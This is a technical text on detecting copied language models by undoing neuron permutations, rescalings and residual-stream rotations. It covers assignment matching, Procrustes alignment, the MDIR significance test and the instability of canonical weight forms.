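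The running time of a pass grows with the number of layers and the cube of their width. On one V100 graphics card, the whole procedure took 3 seconds for a small network with 512 neurons per layer, 33 seconds for ResNet50 and 194 seconds for a ResNet20 with 32 times the usual width. In a handful of tests where Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network themselves, the algorithm recovered the known order exactly in three or four passes.

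The problem is easier in a transformer, because the hidden neurons of an MLP connect to other layers only through the residual stream. If the residual coordinates are in their original order, each MLP is a separate assignment problem with an exact solution. If the copyist has shuffled the coordinates too, the examiner can usually recover their order from the embedding matrix E. The tokenizer fixes the order of E's rows, so the examiner only has to match the columns, which is a single assignment problem. The examiner should use the absolute values of the similarities, because a copyist can also flip the signs of coordinates. Rotated coordinates need the methods of the next section.

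### Matching by responses, or by training

Activation matching pairs neurons by their responses to the same inputs. The examiner runs both models on those inputs, records each neuron's responses as a list of numbers, and solves the assignment problem to maximize the total similarity between paired lists. Each layer can be matched separately because a neuron's responses don't depend on how the other neurons are ordered. Ainsworth and colleagues found that dot products and correlations work equally well as similarity measures.

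Activation matching lets an examiner match neurons before undoing a rotation of the residual stream or a replacement of γ, because these change the rows of G but leave the hidden neurons' responses the same. This advantage matters little in merging. Rescaling a neuron's row of U multiplies its response by a constant, possibly a negative one, but the examiner can allow for this by comparing absolute correlations or by using only the gate's response.

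The method requires running both models on suitable text, which doesn't have to be their training data. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, found that the number of sentences had no strong effect on how well the models merged. They suspect that the type of text matters more. A neuron that barely responds to any of the chosen text can't be matched reliably. Independent models can also learn neurons that respond alike, so after matching neurons by their responses, the examiner should reorder the weights to fit and check whether the two models' weights agree.

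Ainsworth and colleagues also describe a method that learns the permutation by training. It keeps an adjustable set of weights and, at each step, uses weight matching to reorder the examined model so that it is as close as possible to those weights. It then averages the reordered model with the reference model and measures the averaged model's loss on training data. A permutation can't change by a small amount, so gradient descent can't adjust it directly. Instead, the method applies the gradient to the adjustable weights as if the matching step weren't there, which is called a straight-through estimator.

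This method needs training data and a full training loop, and it gave only slightly better merged models than the other two methods. It also optimizes how well the merged model performs, which doesn't matter to someone tracing a copy. Weight matching is the natural first choice for an examiner because it needs no data, but activation matching is better if the residual stream may have been rotated.

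### Heads first, then coordinates

Matching all the coordinates of an attention block at once can pair coordinates from one head with coordinates from several others. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) calls this head contamination. The resulting reordering doesn't preserve the block's output.

Verma and Elbayad, like Rinaldi and colleagues, match whole heads and the coordinates within each pair of heads, but the two methods score the heads differently. Verma and Elbayad compare the heads' responses. They find the best order of the coordinates for every possible pair of heads, then use the resulting scores in a second assignment problem that pairs the heads. Rinaldi and colleagues compare the singular values of each head's query, key and value matrices, which don't depend on the order of the coordinates. They solve one assignment problem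 to pair the heads, then order the coordinates only within the matched pairs.

Rinaldi and colleagues tested the two kinds of scoring by moving a fine-tuning update between two image models with different pretraining. On satellite images, the update raised accuracy by 4.95 percentage points when they matched heads by singular values. The gain was 1.32 points when they scored heads by their best inner order, using weights instead of responses, and 2.22 points when they left the heads in their given order. Matching by singular values also did better on two other tasks, though by only 0.25 points on one of them. The choice of score should matter much less for a copied model, because a head's true counterpart matches clearly better than other heads under either score.

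Neither method fits a Llama-type model without changes. RoPE already fixes the order of the coordinate pairs inside W_Q and W_K. Between W_V and W_O, someone copying the model can insert any invertible matrix, and a search over reorderings would miss most of these. Such a matrix can change the singular values of W_V, so it is safer to match heads by the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, computed for each head from folded weights.

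With grouped-query attention, the examiner matches groups first and then the query heads within each group. For Llama 3.1-8B, this means one 8 × 8 table and eight 4 × 4 tables per layer. After pairing the heads, the examiner can use ordinary least squares to find the matrix that maps one version of W_V to the other.

As with rotations, a standard transformer allows only one order of the residual stream's coordinates for the whole model. Rinaldi and colleagues allow different orders at different points by replacing the skip connections, which normally pass the vector on unchanged, with permutations that convert between these orders.

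### Copies and independent models

Most research on matching neurons comes from people who want to merge separately trained networks by averaging their weights. The neurons in those networks learned different things, so they look for the least bad pairing. An examiner undoing a shuffle has a far easier problem, because a correct pairing already exists.

A rough calculation shows how easily a neuron can be matched to its copy in a fine-tuned model. Two unrelated rows of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. If the rows behave like random vectors, the best match for a neuron among 14,336 unrelated ones has a cosine of only about 0.06, and the highest cosine among all pairs is about 0.09. A neuron and its exact copy have a cosine of 1. Adding random noise five times as long as the row would still leave a cosine of about 0.2. Rows in trained networks share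 some common directions, so unrelated rows have higher cosines than this estimate, but fine-tuning changes weights far less than that much noise would.

In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuned models whose weights had been disguised to keep them confidential on untrusted hardware. Using the public base model, they recovered 99.92–100% of the hidden positions across six combinations of model and task, including BERT-base and GPT-2, which are small by current standards. The result depends on having the right base model, but it is strong evidence that reordering alone is a poor way to hide a model's origin.

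Independently trained models still look very different after matching. Verma and Elbayad matched five BERT models that differed in initialization and training data order. The average correlation between matched neurons' responses was at most 0.3 in every layer. Matching raised this average, but part of the increase is automatic because the algorithm picks the pairs that correlate best. A baseline from independent models must therefore use the same matching procedure.

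### Why successful merging is not evidence of copying

Researchers usually judge a merge by its loss barrier. They interpolate linearly between the two models' weights and measure how far the loss rises above the average of the two models' losses. A barrier of zero means that every interpolated model works about as well as the original two.

In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues reported the first zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and had to be much wider than usual. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. The method also failed on networks early in training and on some trained with unsuitable learning rates. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two small networks that solve the same task perfectly but do its two steps in opposite order. Averaging these networks works poorly however their neurons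 are reordered.

Transformers turned out to be harder. For the independent BERT models, Verma and Elbayad got these barriers when they matched the MLP neurons and varied the treatment of attention:

| Treatment of attention | Loss barrier | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 4.31 | 0.21 |
| Heads in given order, coordinates matched | 4.13 | 0.20 |
| All coordinates matched, ignoring heads | 3.97 | 0.25 |
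| Heads matched, then coordinates | 3.71 | 0.23 |

Matching heads first gave the lowest barrier, but it beat ignoring heads by only about the size of the standard errors. Reordering the residual stream raised the barrier. With only the residual components merged, it was 4.95 when the coordinates stayed in place and at least 7.34 under every learned order. In *PLeaS*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2024) got better merges of image models by averaging only the best-matched neurons and keeping both versions of the rest, which makes the merged model larger.

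Later work found that permutations alone were too narrow a class of transformations. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in some multi-layer regression networks, rescaling can make the barrier arbitrarily high even when reordering certain neurons is allowed. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) also allows rotations and general invertible maps, and reports low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models and between vision transformers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that large pretrained transformers can show the same effect.

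So a low loss barrier after alignment doesn't show that two models share ancestry. As alignment methods improve, more independently trained models will merge well, which makes a successful merge weak evidence of copying.

### Signs of a bad match

The most useful check is the margin, a neuron's similarity to its assigned partner minus its similarity to the best alternative. In the three-neuron example, reference neuron 1 has a margin of −2 because it resembles examined neuron 1 more than it resembles its assigned partner. One negative margin is unremarkable among three neurons with two coordinates each, but in a real layer of a copied model, nearly all the margins should be large and positive. A few small ones may come from neurons with tiny weights or near-duplicates, and mismatching those hardly changes the output. Small margins throughout a layer mean that the pairing is mostly arbitrary.

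The examiner can also match the neurons three times, using G, U and D separately. In a copy, the three resulting orders should agree, whereas unrelated orders would agree on almost no neurons. If the orders agree for neurons that are well separated in each matrix but differ elsewhere, the examiner can keep only the pairs for those well-separated neurons.

When layers are coupled, the result may also depend on where the algorithm starts. The examiner should run it from several random orders and compare the pairings as well as the final scores, since very different pairings can score almost equally well. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) examines how much the results of weight matching vary between runs and develops a method that aligns several networks consistently without choosing one of them as the reference. If a third related model is available, such as an official fine-tuned version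 of the reference model, the examiner can also check the pairings for consistency. Matching the reference model to the third model and the third model to the examined one should give the same pairs as matching the reference and examined models directly.

A failed match doesn't prove that two models are independent. Whoever copied the model may have rotated the residual stream, which makes weight matching fail, though activation matching may still succeed. They may also have added or removed neurons, so that no complete one-to-one pairing exists.

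## Undoing rotations of the residual stream

A rotation of the residual stream mixes all the coordinates, so reordering them can't undo it. But the tokenizer fixes which row of the embedding matrix belongs to which token, so the examiner can pair each token's vector in one model with its vector in the other. This gives thousands of pairs, and the unknown rotation should map the first vector in each pair to the second. Procrustes alignment computes exactly the rotation or reflection that best fits these pairs.

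### Solving for the rotation

Let E and E′ contain the reference and examined embeddings of the n tokens that both models share, in the same order. If the examined model is a rotated copy that someone trained a little further, then E′ = ERᵀ + N, where N is a small change. The examiner looks for the orthogonal matrix X that minimizes the sum of squared differences between E′ and EXᵀ:

‖E′ − EXᵀ‖² = ‖E′‖² + ‖E‖² − 2 tr(MXᵀ), where M = E′ᵀE

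The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on X, so the task is to make tr(MXᵀ) as large as possible. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition M = YΣZᵀ, where Y and Z are orthogonal and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values. Substituting this gives

tr(MXᵀ) = tr(ΣZᵀXᵀY)

The product ZᵀXᵀY is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace therefore can't exceed the sum of the singular values, and it reaches that sum when ZᵀXᵀY = I, which means X = YZᵀ. The examiner computes M, decomposes it and drops the singular values. M is d × d regardless of the vocabulary size.

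Here is an example with three tokens and two coordinates. The true rotation is 53.1 degrees, with cosine 0.6 and sine 0.8.

| Token | Reference | Rotated exactly | Examined, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.3, 1.5) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.7) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.3, 1.5) |

M has rows (2.3, −1.1) and (4.5, 2.2), and its singular values are 5.29 and 1.89. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives X, with rows (0.626, −0.780) and (0.780, 0.626), a rotation of 51.2 degrees. Without the noise, the same steps recover the true rotation of 53.1 degrees exactly, so the noise caused an error of about two degrees.

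Some software for this problem accepts only proper rotations and excludes reflections. RMSNorm allows both, so the examiner should turn that restriction off.

### Order of work for a language model

1. Fold γ into the following matrices in both models.
2. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain and compute X from their embeddings.
3. Check X on data that the fit didn't use, such as the unembedding. If the model is a copy with separate E and F, F′X should be close to F.
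4. Undo the rotation in every layer. Matrices that read from the residual stream become W′X, and those that write to it become XᵀW′.
5. Match neurons and heads as in the previous section.
6. Solve for the remaining changes inside each head.

No γ comes before E, so step 2 would work without folding, but steps 3 and 4 would not.

In step 6, W_V and W_O need only the least-squares fit already described. For W_Q and W_K in a model with RoPE, the examiner can treat the two rows of a coordinate pair as the real and imaginary parts of one complex row. In a copy, the examined row of W_Q equals the reference row times a complex number with some angle φ and magnitude r. As a check, the factor for the matching row of W_K should have the same angle φ and a magnitude of 1/r.

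Theus and colleagues follow a similar order when they merge models, but they fit one rotation to the weights along the whole residual path. In a shuffled copy, the examiner doesn't yet know which rows of G correspond, so starting with the embeddings is safer. After matching the neurons, the examiner can add the paired rows of G to the fit and solve for the rotation again.

### MDIR

Procrustes alignment returns a rotation for any two models, related or not. MDIR (Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction), the method of Zhang and Goldstein, builds a statistical test from this rotation. It first uses polar decomposition to express M as an orthogonal matrix times a symmetric matrix that only stretches. The orthogonal factor is the Procrustes solution X.

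MDIR then looks for a permutation inside X. If the copyist left the coordinates alone, X is close to the identity matrix, and if they shuffled the coordinates, it is close to a permutation matrix. The Hungarian algorithm finds the permutation P with the largest trace t = tr(PXᵀ). An exact copy gives t = d, because P and X are then equal. The p-value is approximately

p = d! · exp(−t²/2)

The exponential is the chance that a uniformly random rotation has a trace of at least t. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, which lie on the unit circle in the complex plane. In a random rotation they spread out almost evenly and nearly cancel, so the trace behaves like a standard normal variable. A large trace requires many eigenvalues to cluster near 1. Zhang and Goldstein calculate the probability of this by treating the eigenvalues as particles that repel one another. For traces up to d/2, the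 probability is exp(−t²/2) to leading order as d grows, and for larger traces it is smaller than this formula gives. The factor d! accounts for MDIR choosing the best of d! permutations.

For d = 4096, the natural logarithm of d! is about 29,979. The bound falls below 1 only when t²/2 exceeds this, so t must be greater than about 245. That is 6% of the maximum, but not far above what unrelated models give. The entries of a random rotation of this size are typically about 1/64, and the largest in each row averages about 3.6/64, so the best permutation can't average more than about 4096 × 3.6/64, or 230. The p-value falls extremely fast above 245 and is about 10⁻¹⁶⁶⁰ at t = 260.

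If the permutation P is significant, MDIR uses it to relate the two residual streams. Otherwise, it uses X. It can then repeat the calculation on the query, key, value and up matrices of each layer.

### What the p-value assumes

The p-value assumes that the rotation between two independent models is uniformly random. Zhang and Goldstein prove this when the examined embedding matrix consists of independent Gaussian numbers, as it does before training. Training preserves this property if the optimizer treats all rotations alike, because rotating the initial weights then produces the same trained model in rotated coordinates. If both models learn the same token meanings, they fit better after alignment, but the rotation that aligns them is still random, which is a good reason to test the rotation rather than the quality of the fit.

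AdamW adjusts the step size of each coordinate separately, so it doesn't treat all rotations alike. Individual coordinates can therefore acquire special roles, and independent models might develop some of the same roles. Sweeney compared Qwen2-0.5B with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which he treats as separate pretraining runs, and found that 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner in the other model across three kinds of text. He matched coordinates by their activations, and the embeddings may not show the same pattern. But if a few dozen coordinates in a model with d = 4096 gave entries near 1 in X, two independent models could pass the threshold with an extremely small p-value. The examiner should therefore also compute t for models of the same width that are known to be independent.

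MDIR also assumes that further training, even with AdamW, barely rotates a model relative to its source. If this assumption fails, MDIR fails to detect that the two models are related, which is a less serious error than a false accusation of copying.

### How MDIR did in tests

MDIR separated related from unrelated pairs without error on the benchmark LeaFBench. Zhang and Goldstein also compared 25 further models with one another, and the results agreed with all the relationships they knew of. They then tested whether noise in the embeddings could hide a copy. For Llama-3.2-3B, noise at level 1 is as large as the weights themselves:

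| Noise level | t/d | Cosine similarity | Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 54.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.9993 | 0.958 | 51.3% |
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.707 | 26.0% |
| 3 | 0.931 | 0.316 | 24.9% |

The noise made the model useless long before it noticeably lowered the trace, because noise is independent from token to token and largely averages out in M. If embeddings behave like random vectors, noise at level ν lowers t/d by roughly dν²/(4n). With 3,072 coordinates (d) and 128,256 tokens (n), that is a drop of 0.6% at level 1 and 5.4% at level 3, close to the measured 0.8% and 6.9%.

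In a harder test, Zhang and Goldstein deleted the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained new ones from scratch with a different tokenizer, while continuing to train the other weights. After 3.28 billion tokens, MDIR matched 828 of the 896 coordinates correctly, with a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. By the end of training, at 12.05 billion tokens, it matched all 896, although the trace was only 36% of its maximum. Evidently, the inherited layers force the new embeddings into the old coordinates.

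At 1.64 billion tokens, the trace was 94.5, below the threshold of about 102 for this width, so MDIR reported no significant match, but 110 coordinates were already in their correct positions. MDIR assumes that unrelated models yield a random permutation, which leaves one coordinate in place on average. Under that assumption, the chance of 110 or more staying in place is below 1 in 110!, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁸. When the copyist hasn't shuffled the coordinates, testing only the original order is far more sensitive because the factor d! disappears.

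Zhang and Goldstein trained four models of 291 million parameters, using two random seeds and two datasets, to check that shared data doesn't produce a match. Models with the same seed matched clearly, but those with different seeds showed no significant match. The attention matrices of models with different seeds did share some block-like patterns.

### Disguises that may escape MDIR

Zhang and Goldstein say that MDIR recognizes a permutation combined with a scaling, but that their current numerical methods might miss other combinations, which they leave to future work. They also exclude transformations that work only for particular weights, and they don't guarantee that MDIR will recover a general invertible change between W_V and W_O.

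A general rotation makes the embedding test fail because X is then close to R, which is no closer to a permutation than a random rotation is. Failing to find a match in the embeddings therefore doesn't show that the models are independent. The examiner has to undo X and then match neurons on G. If the model is a copy, this matching should give large margins.

The copyist can defeat the embedding test with a simpler change, by reversing the sign of every residual coordinate, which is an exact symmetry. X is then minus the identity matrix, so every correct pair lowers the trace, and the best permutation avoids them all and gives t = 0. Reversing only half the signs leaves t near d/2, which is still overwhelming evidence, but P gets half the coordinates wrong. Matching on the absolute values of X fixes both problems. It also doubles the options for each coordinate, which multiplies d! by 2ᵈ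 and raises the threshold at d = 4096 from 245 to about 256.

### Rotation matching for merging models

Procrustes alignment also works inside attention heads. Zhang and colleagues, who studied rotations as a symmetry of attention, use it to bring two models closer together before averaging their weights. W_Q and W_K in a head must rotate together, so both contribute to one k × k matrix:

W_Q′W_Qᵀ + W_K′W_Kᵀ

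If the head has biases, they add similar terms. The orthogonal factor of this sum is the best joint rotation, and the same method gives one for W_V and W_O. An optional last step rescales the matrices. Matching took between 1.6 and 3.5 seconds per pair of models. These are the results for plain averaging, as F1 scores for the language models and accuracy for the image model:

| Merged models | Without matching | With matching |
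|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, recognizing names | 60.88 | 60.88 |
| DeBERTa, recognizing names | 27.54 | 31.31 |
| RoBERTa, names in a new dataset | 26.86 | 26.87 |
| DeBERTa, names in a new dataset | 10.80 | 23.30 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 7.60 | 10.22 |

Only DeBERTa improved substantially. The merged image model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was near chance (10%) with or without matching. With a stronger merging method, matching raised its accuracy from 32.08% to 32.50%. RoBERTa may have barely changed because the language models were fine-tuned from common checkpoints, so their heads should have been nearly aligned already.

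The method has two limitations for tracing copies. None of these models uses RoPE, and RoPE would rule out most rotations of W_Q and W_K. Matching also makes unrelated heads look more alike, because the chosen rotation can only reduce the distance between two heads' weights.

### When the embeddings give a poor rotation

If two models share fewer tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, those tokens do not fully determine the rotation. For example, if two models of width 4096 share 3,000 tokens, at least 1,096 directions are undetermined, and the software fills them in arbitrarily. Tokenizers may also mark a leading space differently, so the examiner should convert both vocabularies to one convention before looking for common tokens.

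Even with enough tokens, directions in which the embeddings hardly vary give unreliable results. A theorem by Li (1995), which *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019) restates, bounds the error. If M changes by Δ, the orthogonal factor changes by at most

2‖Δ‖ / (σ + σ′)

where σ and σ′ are the smallest singular values before and after the change. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 0.01 has the identity as its orthogonal factor. Changing 0.01 to −0.01 reverses the second coordinate, although M has changed by only 0.02. That is as large a change as the bound allows. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (2018) finds the same weakness in both its upper and lower bounds on the alignment error, so it is a real effect and not just a loose estimate.

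Near-equal singular values are harmless here. Columns of Y and Z that share a singular value can rotate among themselves, which makes the individual columns unstable, but Y and Z rotate together, so YZᵀ doesn't change. The examiner only needs to look for singular values near zero. Adding the rows of F or matched rows of G can strengthen the directions with those values.

A moderately good fit is also weak evidence of copying, because independent models learn similar relations between tokens. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) compared the embeddings of two sizes of the multilingual model XLM-R and found that, on average, 60 of a token's 100 nearest neighbours were the same in both. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) measured the distances among 20,000 tokens and found that they were highly correlated between most models of the same family. Some of that correlation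 may come from shared weights, since Meta made Llama-3.2-1B and 3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B. The similarity extends beyond embeddings. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), a simple classifier of meaning trained on one model was 66% accurate on others, compared with 72% on its own model and 12.5% by chance.

Sweeney tested how well a single rotation could align two separately pretrained models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, by fitting it to 70,656 of their residual-stream vectors. On new text, the rotation explained 14.6% of the variance, while a general linear map explained 46.7%. If one model were an exact copy of the other, a rotation would explain nearly all of the variance.

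### When the embeddings have been replaced

If someone has replaced the embeddings and trained the model further, as in the Qwen test, the new embeddings may still give a rough estimate of the rotation. When R is a general rotation, the examiner can't correct this estimate by rounding it to a permutation, but it can still be good enough to start with. If X overlaps with the true rotation by 36%, the rows of G should have a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with their counterparts after alignment, far above the about 0.06 expected for the best unrelated row at width 4096. The examiner can therefore match the neurons, use the paired rows to compute a better rotation, and repeat both steps until nothing changes.

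If the new embeddings are useless for finding the rotation, the examiner can align activations. The examiner runs both models on the same text, records their residual-stream vectors at the same depth, and uses these in place of the rows of E and E′ in the Procrustes calculation. If the tokenizers differ, the vectors should come from places where both models have just finished the same word. The examiner needs at least d independent vectors, and preferably many times more. Reorderings and sign changes need far less data, and Sweeney recovered a known one in TinyLlama from 22 tokens. In some comparisons, he leaves out the first two positions of each text. The examiner should test the rotation on new text, because a rotation with millions of free parameters can fit well by chance.

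A safer method uses activations only to match the neurons, which can be done before the rotation is known. It then computes the rotation from the weights alone, using the paired rows of the folded G. Llama 3.1-8B has 458,752 such rows across its 32 layers, more than three times the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The examiner can compute the rotation from half the layers and test it on the rest. If one model is a copy of the other, the same rotation aligns both halves. If the models are independent, there is no reason to expect a rotation fitted to some layers to align the neurons of the others.

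## Putting one model into a standard form, and where this is unstable

Aligning two models requires both sets of weights and must be repeated for every new pair. A registry of known models would be easier to use if it stored one record per model and compared each new model with those records. A standard, or canonical, form would allow this by using a fixed rule to choose one representative from all the equivalent settings of a model's weights. Every equivalent version of a model would then reduce to the same numbers, and ordinary cosine similarity could compare the results. This works for exact copies but mostly fails for fine-tuned ones, because a small change to the weights can change the standard form completely.

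*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a small working registry of fingerprints for 37 base models. Each fingerprint takes up about 1.5 MB, and the tool computes it for a 7-billion-parameter model by reading 100–300 MB of a 15 GB download. Part of the fingerprint is a sample of weights from positions that depend only on a matrix's role, layer and size, so samples from two models of the same shape line up without any matching. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that a shuffle or rotation defeats this comparison. If the registry could first put every model into a standard form, the same sample would also work on shuffled or rotated copies.

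### A recipe for a Llama-type model

The files must first use the same layout. The converter for GGUF, a common format for compressed models, reorders the query and key rows of Llama-type models. Bin Adil and Aamir undo this reordering. A 4-bit version of Mistral-7B then has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

The steps below then remove the listed symmetries one by one. The size of a matrix here means the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

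| Step | Rule | If the rule doesn't decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normalization | Fold every γ. Divide E, W_O and D by the root mean square of E's entries and adjust ε to match | always decides |
| 2. Residual axes | Use the eigenvectors of EᵀE as coordinates, in order of decreasing eigenvalue | for equal eigenvalues, use the eigenvectors of FᵀF within the tied directions |
| 3. Signs of the axes | Make the largest entry (by magnitude) in each column of E positive | use the token that comes first in the vocabulary |
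| 4. Up against down | Scale each row of U to length 1 with its largest entry positive, and apply the inverse factor to the column of D | for equal entries, use the first; if the row is zero, set all the neuron's weights to zero |
| 5. Neurons | Sort by decreasing length of the row of G | sort by the length of the column of D, then by the entries in turn |
| 6. Heads | Sort key-value groups by the size of W_O W_V, and query heads within a group by the size of W_QᵀW_K | compare the entries of these products in turn |
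| 7. Query-key pairs | Turn each RoPE pair so that the longest column of its two rows in W_K points along the first axis, and give W_Q and W_K equal size in that pair | use the first of the longest columns |
| 8. Value-output basis | Multiply W_V by the inverse of its first k × k block and W_O by the block itself | use the first k independent columns instead |

If the output is defined as probabilities, the registry should also subtract the average row of F from every row. For a LayerNorm model, step 1 includes moving the mean subtraction into the writing matrices.

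Step 2 works because a rotation R turns EᵀE into REᵀERᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues and rotated eigenvectors. These eigenvectors are the principal axes of the embeddings. The registry should compute them from a fixed list of tokens, since someone copying a model can add new tokens. *SliceGPT* computes its axes from activations instead, but activations depend on the text and sometimes on the number format. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) reports that for three RMSNorm models, including Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest singular value was zero when the model ran in 16-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit. The last few axes computed from such a 16-bit run would be an artefact of rounding.

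*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) rescales each neuron in a ReLU network by dividing its incoming weights by their length and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. Step 4 adapts this rule because, with a SiLU gate, only the neuron's up row can be divided this way.

The rule in step 8 comes from *Weight-Space Physics* (2026), which applies it to a different kind of network. It puts W_V in the form [I | A], with an identity block on the left. The result is unique, because if a change of basis M turns [I | A] into another matrix of this form, comparing the left blocks gives M = I. It can still be unstable, because a random 128 × 128 block typically stretches some directions several hundred times as much as others, and inverting the block magnifies small changes in the directions it stretches least. One could instead split the singular value decomposition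 of W_O W_V between the two matrices, but that brings back principal axes, which have their own weakness, discussed below.

### Two neurons that swap places

Suppose the gate rows of two neurons have lengths 1.001 and 1.000, so step 5 puts them in that order. Fine-tuning then lengthens the second row to 1.002, and the neurons swap places in the standard form even though the weights have hardly changed. If the two rows are unrelated, the cosine similarity at both positions falls from almost 1 to about 0.

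In a real layer, nearly every neuron has close neighbours in gate length. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP. If their gate lengths were evenly spaced between 0.8 and 1.2, neighbours would differ by about 0.00004, and changing one neuron's length by 0.002 would move it past about 55 others.

Much smaller changes are enough to scramble the order. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between Llama-2-7B and Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a light fine-tune of it, which corresponds to a change about 2% as large as the weights. If the change behaved like random noise, it would alter the length of a 4,096-entry row by only about 0.0003, since most of it would be perpendicular to the row. That is still enough to move a row eight or nine places in the sorted list, so only a few per cent of the neurons would keep their positions. After sorting, the cosine similarity for G would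 drop from 0.9998 to a few hundredths, hiding a relationship that was obvious in the raw files.

The tie-breaks in the table don't help, because they apply only when two lengths are exactly equal. Adding decimal places doesn't help either.

### Principal axes that turn

Step 2 has the same weakness. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 1.001 and 1.000 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the coordinate axes as its principal axes. Changing both zeros to 0.002 turns the principal axes by 38 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 2 and 1, the same change would turn them by 0.1 degrees.

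The Davis–Kahan theorem describes this in general. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form. Let a symmetric matrix have eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and change it by a symmetric matrix Δ. The angle θ between the old and new versions of eigenvector j satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖Δ‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

where ‖Δ‖ is the largest singular value of Δ. For the eigenvalues 2 and 1 the bound is 0.004, twice the true value. For 1.001 and 1.000 it is 4, which says nothing, because a sine never exceeds 1. The usual version of the theorem mixes the eigenvalues of both matrices, whereas this one needs only the original's. A registry can therefore work out which axes are reliable when it records a model, before any suspected copy turns up.

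Few axes are likely to pass. If E were a random matrix of the size in Llama 3.1-8B, the 4,096 eigenvalues of EᵀE would lie between about 0.67 and 1.39 times their mean, with an average gap of 0.00017 times the mean. The bound for a typical axis becomes useless once ‖Δ‖ exceeds about 0.00009 times the mean eigenvalue. Trained embeddings usually have some eigenvalues that are far from the rest, and the axes for those should be stable, but most of the other eigenvalues are still close together.

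Closely spaced eigenvalues cause less instability if their eigenvectors are treated as one block. Yu and colleagues prove a similar bound for a block of neighbouring eigenvectors, which depends only on the eigenvalue gaps at the two ends of the block. When those gaps are large, the space the block spans barely moves, although the axes inside it may turn freely. The registry could therefore store blocks instead of single axes, but comparing two blocks would require finding a rotation between them, which is Procrustes alignment again.

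Signs can also flip if each column of E is signed to make its largest entry by magnitude positive. When the two largest entries are 0.500 and −0.501, a change of 0.002 can reverse the whole column. Taking the sign from the column's dot product with a fixed random vector makes it depend on many tokens, but it can still flip. A column that turns by θ radians flips sign with probability θ/π, so if all 4,096 columns turn by 0.01 radians, about 13 flip. Each flip reverses a coordinate throughout the model.

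### Dead, duplicate and cancelling neurons

Some weights lack a unique standard form even without fine-tuning. If a neuron's column of D is zero, its gate and up rows can hold any numbers. At width 4096, that gives it 8,192 free numbers, where an ordinary neuron has one free scale. If two neurons have the same gate row and the same up row, only the sum of their D columns matters, so columns (1, 2) and (3, 0) give the same output as (4, 2) and (0, 0). If the two columns are opposite, the neurons cancel even though neither column is zero, and their gate and up rows can hold any numbers as long as both neurons have the same rows.

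A shared gate row is enough to create extra freedom in a gated MLP. The two neurons together contribute

σ(g·x)(d₁u₁ᵀ + d₂u₂ᵀ)x

where g is the shared gate row, u₁ and u₂ are the up rows, and d₁ and d₂ are the D columns. Any invertible 2 × 2 matrix can mix the up rows if its inverse mixes the D columns, so the pair has four free numbers instead of two. Zhang and Goldstein also note that the set of equivalent weights can gain dimensions when neurons share input weights, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) calls such cases "accidental symmetries".

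Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, works out the full set of equivalent weights for tanh networks with one hidden layer. A network is reducible if one of its neurons is redundant in Sussmann's sense, such as a duplicate, so fewer neurons could compute the same function.

An older algorithm by Rüger and Ossen (1997) flips neurons' signs where needed to make their biases positive, then sorts the neurons by bias. On reducible networks, it can give different results for equivalent weights. Farrugia-Roberts adds an initial reduction stage, which moves a redundant neuron's contribution into another neuron or the output bias and sets the redundant neuron's weights to zero. The algorithm then fixes signs and sorts neurons by incoming weight, breaking ties by bias. He proves that it gives two networks the same result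 exactly when they compute the same function.

He also proves that the equivalent versions of an irreducible tanh network are isolated points, while those of a reducible network, which has redundant neurons, form a connected set. A blank neuron, whose weights are all zero, allows a working neuron to move to a new position without changing the function. One can copy the working neuron's incoming weights to the blank neuron, which has no effect while the blank neuron's outgoing weights are zero, then gradually shift the outgoing weights across, and finally set the old neuron's remaining weights to zero. If at least half the neurons are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent networks.

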